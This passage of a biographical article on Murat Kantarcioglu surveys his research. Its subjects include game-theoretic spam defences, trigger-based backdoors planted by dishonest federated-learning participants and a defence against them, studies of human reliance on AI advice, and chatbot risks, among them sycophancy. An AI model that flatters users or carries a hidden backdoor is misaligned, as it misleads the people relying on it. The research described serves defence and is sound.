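| 100% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 42.8% | 45.4% |

Against moderate attacks, the restrained version kept much more of its accuracy. No method can help in the last row, because each spam example has become an exact copy of an innocent one. Zhou and colleagues wrote that the restrained version loses nothing when there is no attack, but at this setting it lost between one and two percentage points.

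The free-range version could be far too pessimistic. At its most pessimistic settings, it classified 60.6% of the web pages correctly at every attack strength, as if it were labeling every page spam.

### Several kinds of attacker

A single decision boundary, however conservative, gives every attacker the same fixed target. Attackers also differ in how much they change their data, and some can alter legitimate examples as well as malicious ones. In 2016 Zhou and Kantarcioglu proposed a "nested" game for a defender who does not know which kinds of attacker to expect.

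At the lower level, the defender plays a separate game against each type of attacker, and each game produces a classifier suited to that attacker. At the upper level, the defender assigns a probability to each classifier and draws one at random for every prediction. The attackers may know the probabilities, but not which classifier will be drawn.

An invented example shows why chance helps. Suppose that spammers can choose between two disguises, and that the defender has two classifiers.

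| | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A catches | 90% | 30% |
| Classifier B catches | 40% | 80% |
| A 40% of the time, B 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the defender always uses A, the spammers choose disguise 2 and the defender catches 30%. If the defender always uses B, they choose disguise 1 and the defender catches 40%. By mixing the two, the defender catches 60% whatever the spammers do.

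Finding the best probabilities is computationally hard in general. Zhou and Kantarcioglu simplified the problem by assuming that attackers act independently, which let them solve one game for each type of attacker. In their tests on artificial and real data, the nested approach was a more reliable defence against mixed attackers. Quadri, at Victoria University in Melbourne, later applied the idea to deep neural networks that classify images.

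In *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) described the limits of game-theoretic models. An equilibrium may not exist, or may take too long to compute. Real opponents do not always act rationally, and a defender who keeps to the equilibrium strategy against a weak opponent misses the chance to exploit that opponent's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues still considered the equilibrium strategy the best choice unless another was clearly more likely to succeed, because underestimating an opponent is risky.

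### The 2018 textbook

Kantarcioglu wrote the book *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) with Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, who had also worked on the re-identification game. Vorobeychik, whose interests were similar, had argued in *Adversarial AI* (2016) that attacks on learning systems, the sharing of private data and even vaccine design can all be treated as security games, which are Stackelberg games in which the defender moves first.

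The book is a technical introduction to the field. It reviews machine learning and its uses against adversaries, then divides attacks into two main groups. In decision-time attacks, someone alters the input to a finished model, as the PDF attackers did. In poisoning attacks, someone tampers with the data from which the model learns. The book covers defences against both and has a separate chapter on deep learning, where tiny changes to an image can cause errors. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Zhou's 2017 essay describes an experiment in which attackers who knew everything about a network fooled it 97% of the time by changing an average of about 4% of each input.

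### Backdoors in federated learning

In the same essay, the three considered poisoning less practical than altering inputs later, because the attacker first has to gain access to the training data. Federated learning, which trains one model across many participants such as phones or hospitals, removes this obstacle. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. Since the server never receives the data, a dishonest participant can train on anything.

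Such a participant can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might identify shoes correctly in ordinary pictures but label sandals as sneakers when a small plus sign appears in the corner. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor, because the test pictures have no plus sign.

In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020), Mustafa Safa Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and the statistician Yulia Gel, all at Dallas, proposed a defence that changes only one step on the server. They reasoned that attackers and honest participants must push at least some of the model's parameters in opposite directions. For each parameter, the server adds 1 for every participant whose update would raise it and subtracts 1 for every participant whose update would lower it. If the total, ignoring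 its sign, reaches a threshold, the server applies the average update as usual. If not, it reverses the sign of the learning rate, which moves the parameter the other way.

Take ten participants with equal amounts of data, a threshold of four and a learning rate of 1. (The sizes of the updates are invented.)

| Participants | Size of each update | Total of signs | Average update | Actual change |
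|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 up, 2 down | 0.01 | 6 | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| 6 up, 4 down | 0.01 up, 0.03 down | 2 | −0.006 | +0.006 |
| 6 up, 4 down | 0.01 | 2 | +0.002 | −0.002 |

In the second row, the reversal stops four participants from outweighing the other six by sending larger updates. The third row shows a drawback that arises because the server cannot tell who is honest. When participants disagree for innocent reasons, the server can move a parameter in the opposite direction from the one most of them favor.

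The server also counts only the direction of each update, not its size. If the two dissenters in the first row each sent −0.1, the average would be −0.012, and the server would apply it because the signs would still total 6. Ozdayi and colleagues noted that their method can be combined with clipping, which limits the size of each participant's update.

They tested it on three collections of small images, with a tenth of the participants dishonest.

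| Images | Backdoor success: no defence | Backdoor success: defence | Overall accuracy: no defence | Overall accuracy: defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100% | 0% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| Handwritten digits (Federated EMNIST) | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 88.6% | 9.0% | 79.4% | 77.5% |

A model trained without any attack mistook 6.6% of dogs for horses, which is close to the 9.0% in the last row. The participants had similar data in the first and third tests. In the second, more realistic test, each of 3,383 users had a different mix of digits, and the defence reduced accuracy more. In the main comparison on clothing, three rival defences left the backdoor working at least 99.5% of the time. When the researchers added much more noise to one of them, which takes the median update instead of the average, the backdoor worked 10.5% of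 the time, but accuracy fell to 85.8%.

### Weaknesses of the defence

The threshold is hard to set because it should be higher than the number of dishonest participants, which the server does not know. If all four dissenters in the example were attackers, the researchers' guideline would require a threshold of at least five.

Preparing for more attackers also costs accuracy. In tests on clothing with 40 participants, the defence blocked the backdoor completely even when 40% of them were dishonest, but accuracy fell as the researchers raised the threshold:

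| Dishonest participants | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| 40% | 92.7% | 82.5% |

The defence also slows training, but Ozdayi and colleagues found that a server could avoid much of the delay by turning the defence on late. On the clothing data, they turned it on in round 41, when the backdoor worked every time, and the backdoor was gone by round 124. On the digit data, turning it on late with the original threshold of seven cut the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 2%, but the rate then rose to 45%. A threshold of eight kept the rate at 1.4% but lowered accuracy to 93.4%.

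The results also include one unexplained failure of the defence, a run in which a backdoor triggered by a copyright logo succeeded 98.7% of the time. The backdoor almost never succeeded in similar runs with slightly different settings, so the figure may be a misprint.

The paper's mathematical analysis gives only limited reassurance, because it assumes that the server reverses any given parameter less than a quarter of the time and even then does not prove that training settles at a good solution. The clothing and digit tests used a network of about 1.2 million parameters, which was small even in 2020.

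### Tracing ransomware payments

Gel and Kantarcioglu also worked with Cuneyt Akcora on blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments. Criminals who use ransomware lock a victim's files and usually demand payment in Bitcoin. Anyone can see the payments, but not who owns the addresses that receive them. In *BitcoinHeist* (2020), Akcora, Yitao Li, Gel and Kantarcioglu tried to identify ransomware addresses from the way money moved around them. They divided the ledger into 24-hour periods and described each address by features such as how much it received, how many payments flowed into it, and whether coins had been split up, sent along different routes and merged again. They used topological data analysis, which studies the shape of data, to group addresses with similar patterns, and treated an unknown address as suspect if it fell among known ransomware addresses. The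 method found ransomware payments more accurately than existing rules of thumb, and the team released its data for other researchers.

### Honours

The Association for Computing Machinery named Kantarcioglu a Distinguished Scientist in 2016. The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected him a Fellow in 2020, with a citation that mentions adversarial machine learning. He became a Fellow of the IEEE in 2022.

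## Virginia Tech and public views on AI, 2024–2026

Kantarcioglu moved to Virginia Tech in September 2024. The university's notice for a seminar he gave there on 13 September, *Securing Big Data in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists him as a professor of computer science. He is also a core faculty member at the university's Sanghani Center for Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics and a faculty fellow of the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, a network of Virginia universities that work on cybersecurity.

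He had worked with Danfeng (Daphne) Yao of Virginia Tech several years earlier on CryptoGuard (2019), a tool that searches very large Java programs for mistakes in their use of cryptography and aims to raise few false alarms. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists their co-authors as Sazzadur Rahaman, Ya Xiao, Sharmin Afrose, Fahad Shaon, Ke Tian and Miles Frantz. In 2022 Yao, Kantarcioglu and 13 others published an article about their experience developing such a tool for programmers.

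In 2025 the American College of Medical Informatics, part of the American Medical Informatics Association, elected Kantarcioglu a fellow. He attributed his election to his work with colleagues at Vanderbilt on genomic data and record linkage. The All of Us programme and the National Cancer Institute have adopted parts of that work, according to Virginia Tech's *Murat Kantarcioglu named fellow of the American College of Medical Informatics*.

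The Vanderbilt collaboration has continued since the move. In 2025 Katherine Brown, Malin, Kantarcioglu and others reported that large language models were worse at clinical prediction than locally trained machine learning models. The same year Kantarcioglu spoke about privacy technology in healthcare AI at a conference of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. In 2026 he co-wrote papers on the security of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools.

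### Does AI advice help people decide?

Although most of Kantarcioglu's machine learning research concerned attempts to fool models, he also studied people who rely on them. He began this work at Dallas with Laura Marusich and Jonathan Bakdash, who were then both at the US Army Research Laboratory, and their experiments continued after he moved to Virginia Tech. They tested the effects of adding an explanation, a measure of uncertainty or a persuasive argument to an AI prediction.

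The procedure was much the same each time. Participants recruited online read a short list of facts about a real person and chose between two answers, such as whether a student passed or failed a class. They then rated their confidence and learned whether they were right. Each answer was correct half the time, so a participant who guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

| | Explanations | Uncertainty | Persuasive text |
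|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | 445, then 600 | 320 |
| Test decisions per person | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Tasks | Income; reoffending | Income; credit risk; passing a class | Income; passing a class |
| AI accuracy on each task | 84%; 69% | 88%; 76%; 82% | 72–76%; 67–69% |

### Explanations

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues compared people who had no AI, those who saw an AI prediction, and those who also saw a rule explaining the prediction. The rule gave a few facts about the person being assessed that were enough to determine the model's answer, whatever that person's other details. An invented example is "married and has a graduate degree, so high income".

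On the income task, people did better with the prediction than without it. Those who also saw the rule did slightly better still, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the rule made a significant difference. People working alone scored 63.7% on that task and the model scored 69%, so its predictions could help them only a little.

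Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI. Ten of the 14 had seen the prediction alone, and four had also seen the rule. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This suggests they could spot some of its mistakes, but the rules did not measurably help them do so.

Alufaisan and colleagues pointed out that without the group that saw only predictions, they might have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions. They had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

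### Uncertainty

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, instead told people how certain each of the model's predictions was. They made 100 copies of each record, altered each copy slightly at random, and ran the model on all of them. If nearly every copy gets a 90% chance of passing, the prediction does not depend on small details and is more certain than if the estimates vary widely.

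In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's prediction were much more accurate than people who had no AI. Those who also saw a probability were somewhat more accurate still, though this further gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. Seven of the 148 people who saw the probability outperformed the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only the prediction.

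The second experiment compared four ways of showing the uncertainty: a single probability or a range, each drawn as a needle on a dial or as a plot of dots. The researchers expected the more detailed displays to work better, but found no meaningful difference.

They attributed the benefit to the high quality of their probabilities, which they checked with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For example, a 90% forecast that a student will pass scores 0.01 if the student passes and 0.81 if the student fails. Marusich and colleagues reported that a score of about 0.25 separated the model's correct predictions from its mistakes very accurately.

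This check is weaker than it sounds because any forecast on the correct side of 50% scores below 0.25 and any forecast on the wrong side scores above it, so the arithmetic almost guarantees the separation. It does not show that 90% of the students with a 90% forecast pass. The check also requires the true answers, which a bank or school does not have when it makes a decision. The researchers said they designed the method for experiments, not real use.

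### Persuasive text

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such arguments help people make decisions. In March 2025, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o make predictions and justify them in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Three groups of participants each saw one style, and a fourth saw only the predictions. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot.

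Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, although the researchers had expected people to follow the AI more often, and decide less accurately, as the text became more persuasive. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, most clearly with the neutral style. The effect seemed to weaken when the text was extremely persuasive, and people in that group took the longest to answer.

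More agreement with a fairly accurate AI would normally improve people's decisions. It did not do so here, apparently because much of the extra agreement was with predictions that were wrong. An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel out when the AI is right 70% of the time:

| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct predictions | 85% | 88% |
| Follows wrong predictions | 55% | 62% |
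| Follows the AI overall | 76% | 80% |
| Makes the right decision | 73% | 73% |

About 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% in the two groups given persuasive explanations. This difference could be due to chance. These shares are far higher than in the earlier studies, probably because GPT-4o was less accurate on these tasks and luck matters more over 20 decisions than over 40 or 50.

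The 2026 results make explanations look riskier than they did in 2020. The short rules did not measurably change how often people followed the AI, whereas GPT-4o's prose made people more willing to follow it without making them better at judging it. The evidence is tentative because the researchers had not planned in advance to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, and the two studies used different models and partly different tasks.

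Of the three additions, only the probability improved accuracy, so a designer who can include only one has the most reason to include the probability. However, none of the studies compared a probability directly with a written explanation. All the participants were members of the public, and an expert who has information that the model lacks may use its advice differently.

### Rewarding whistleblowers and refusing to build some models

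Kantarcioglu and Elena Ferrari, a computer scientist at the University of Insubria in Italy, argued in *Research Challenges at the Intersection of Big Data, Security and Privacy* (2019) that better cryptography alone would not persuade organisations to share data. For example, a hospital may earn more by repeating a laboratory test than by obtaining the result from another hospital. Kantarcioglu and Ferrari called for research that combines computer science with economics and psychology.

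They also doubted that technology alone could stop companies from using people's data in ways they had not agreed to. Their example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users. They suggested combining technical controls with legal and economic measures, such as rewards for insiders who report misuse. This proposal suits the problem well. Access controls can stop an unauthorised employee from opening a file, but when a company itself decides to misuse data, its staff may be the only people who know.

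Kantarcioglu and Ferrari went further and asked whether people should build certain models at all, such as one that predicts intelligence. They did not propose a test for which models to rule out. Such a test would be hard to write because researchers sometimes build an intrusive model to warn people about it, as Kantarcioglu and his colleagues had done when they predicted Facebook users' politics.

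### How much risk is acceptable?

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on managing the risks of AI. In *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Kantarcioglu urged the agency to focus on realistic threats and to make resistance to attacks such as data poisoning one of its main principles. He returned to this theme in a 2023 essay, *A Risk-Aware Paradigm for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

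The paper attached to his comments, UT Dallas' *Managing Risks for AI*, compares the approach to the grading of door locks. Testers kick the door and try to pick the lock, and the grade depends on how well the lock holds up. A developer could likewise attack an AI model in several realistic ways and measure how often each attack works. The developer would then look for the version of the model that achieves the

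highest usefulness U, subject to Rᵢ ≤ γᵢ for every threat i,

where Rᵢ is the measured risk from a threat and γᵢ is the most risk that the developer will accept. The developer can adjust the model by removing sensitive details from the training data, changing the training settings or filtering the output.

Suppose that a hospital will accept a model only if attackers can guess a patient's diagnosis at most 60% of the time and can tell whether someone's record was in the training data at most 55% of the time. (The figures are invented.)

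| Protection | Accuracy | Diagnosis guessed | Training record detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Medium | 86% | 58% | 54% |
| Heavy | 78% | 52% | 51% |

The hospital would choose medium protection, because it is the most accurate version that meets both limits.

The main alternative is differential privacy, which adds enough noise that one person's record can have only a small effect on the result. Its guarantee does not depend on predicting the attack, but strong protection may require so much noise that the model becomes inaccurate. Alufaisan, Kantarcioglu and Zhou had earlier combined the two approaches by using less noise and then removing some of the rules that explained a model's decisions. The result was more accurate and better at resisting attempts to infer people's private details.

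Testing against realistic attacks is a practical way for developers to compare models, but a good score is little evidence that a model will resist attacks nobody has invented yet. Kantarcioglu's padding defence for encrypted search had the same limitation. The combined approach keeps some differential privacy, which provides a weaker fallback guarantee. The formula also does not specify who should set the limits, and a hospital that chooses its own γ is deciding how much risk its patients will bear.

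Kantarcioglu does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or AI regulation, and he left NIST's questions about regulatory requirements and governance blank.

### Using attacks to protect privacy

In the abstract for his 2024 seminar, Kantarcioglu wrote that organisations must protect the data they store if they want to keep public trust and get the full value from that data. He planned to cover everything from controlling who can see the data to building models with it, including his work on federated learning, and to discuss how attacks on AI models could protect people's privacy.

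In slides from an earlier talk also titled *Securing Big Data in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Kantarcioglu gives an example from his research with Vibha Belavadi, Zhou and Thuraisingham. A classifier identified the gender of people in celebrity photographs with 94% accuracy. The researchers then altered only the part of each picture where a pair of glasses would go, and fooled the classifier on all 563 pictures they tried.

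This is a striking result against one known classifier, but a person who posts an altered photograph cannot count on lasting protection. A company can collect altered photographs and train a new classifier on them, while the posted photograph stays the same. Like the spammer in Kantarcioglu's earlier games, the person seeking privacy has to move first.

### Advice for people who use chatbots

Kantarcioglu's most direct advice to the public is in *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a paper he wrote with Chengen Wang of UT Dallas. It reviews research and news reports on ordinary people's use of chatbots, but doesn't cover job losses, criminal misuse or energy use. It cites a survey in which 60% of Americans had used chatbots for information or advice. Of those users, 70% found ChatGPT helpful and 10% said that following its guidance had harmed them.

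They described six risks:

- Chatbots make up facts and present them confidently.
- Their answers can reflect political, racial or gender bias.
- They tend to tell users what they want to hear, a habit known as sycophancy.
- People who rely on them heavily may lose skills or fail to learn them.
- Lonely people may withdraw further from others.
- Companies may store, leak or reuse private conversations.

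The evidence is stronger for some of the six than for others. Invented court cases, for example, are easy to verify. But the link Wang and Kantarcioglu cite between frequent AI use and weaker critical thinking is a correlation, and people less inclined to think critically may use AI more.

Wang and Kantarcioglu recommend that users check important answers elsewhere, practise critical thinking, maintain friendships with real people and keep sensitive information out of their prompts. This advice is sensible, but it puts much of the burden on users, who cannot change how companies train chatbots. The two researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human ratings, because raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one.

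*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) similarly objects that relying on users' vigilance is not enough in dangerous situations, such as when a user is suicidal. People who already know about AI's limitations may be the most likely to seek out advice like this, so the paper recommends public education and mandatory disclosure to reach everyone else. Kantarcioglu's own 2026 experiment gives another reason for doubt, since participants agreed with more of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself in fluent prose.

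Wang and Kantarcioglu's advice to replace names, workplaces and other personal details with made-up ones also has a gap. Ordinary facts can still identify a person, as in Kantarcioglu's research on medical records. Someone who describes a rare illness in a small town may be identifiable even under a made-up name, so it is safer to leave out such details.
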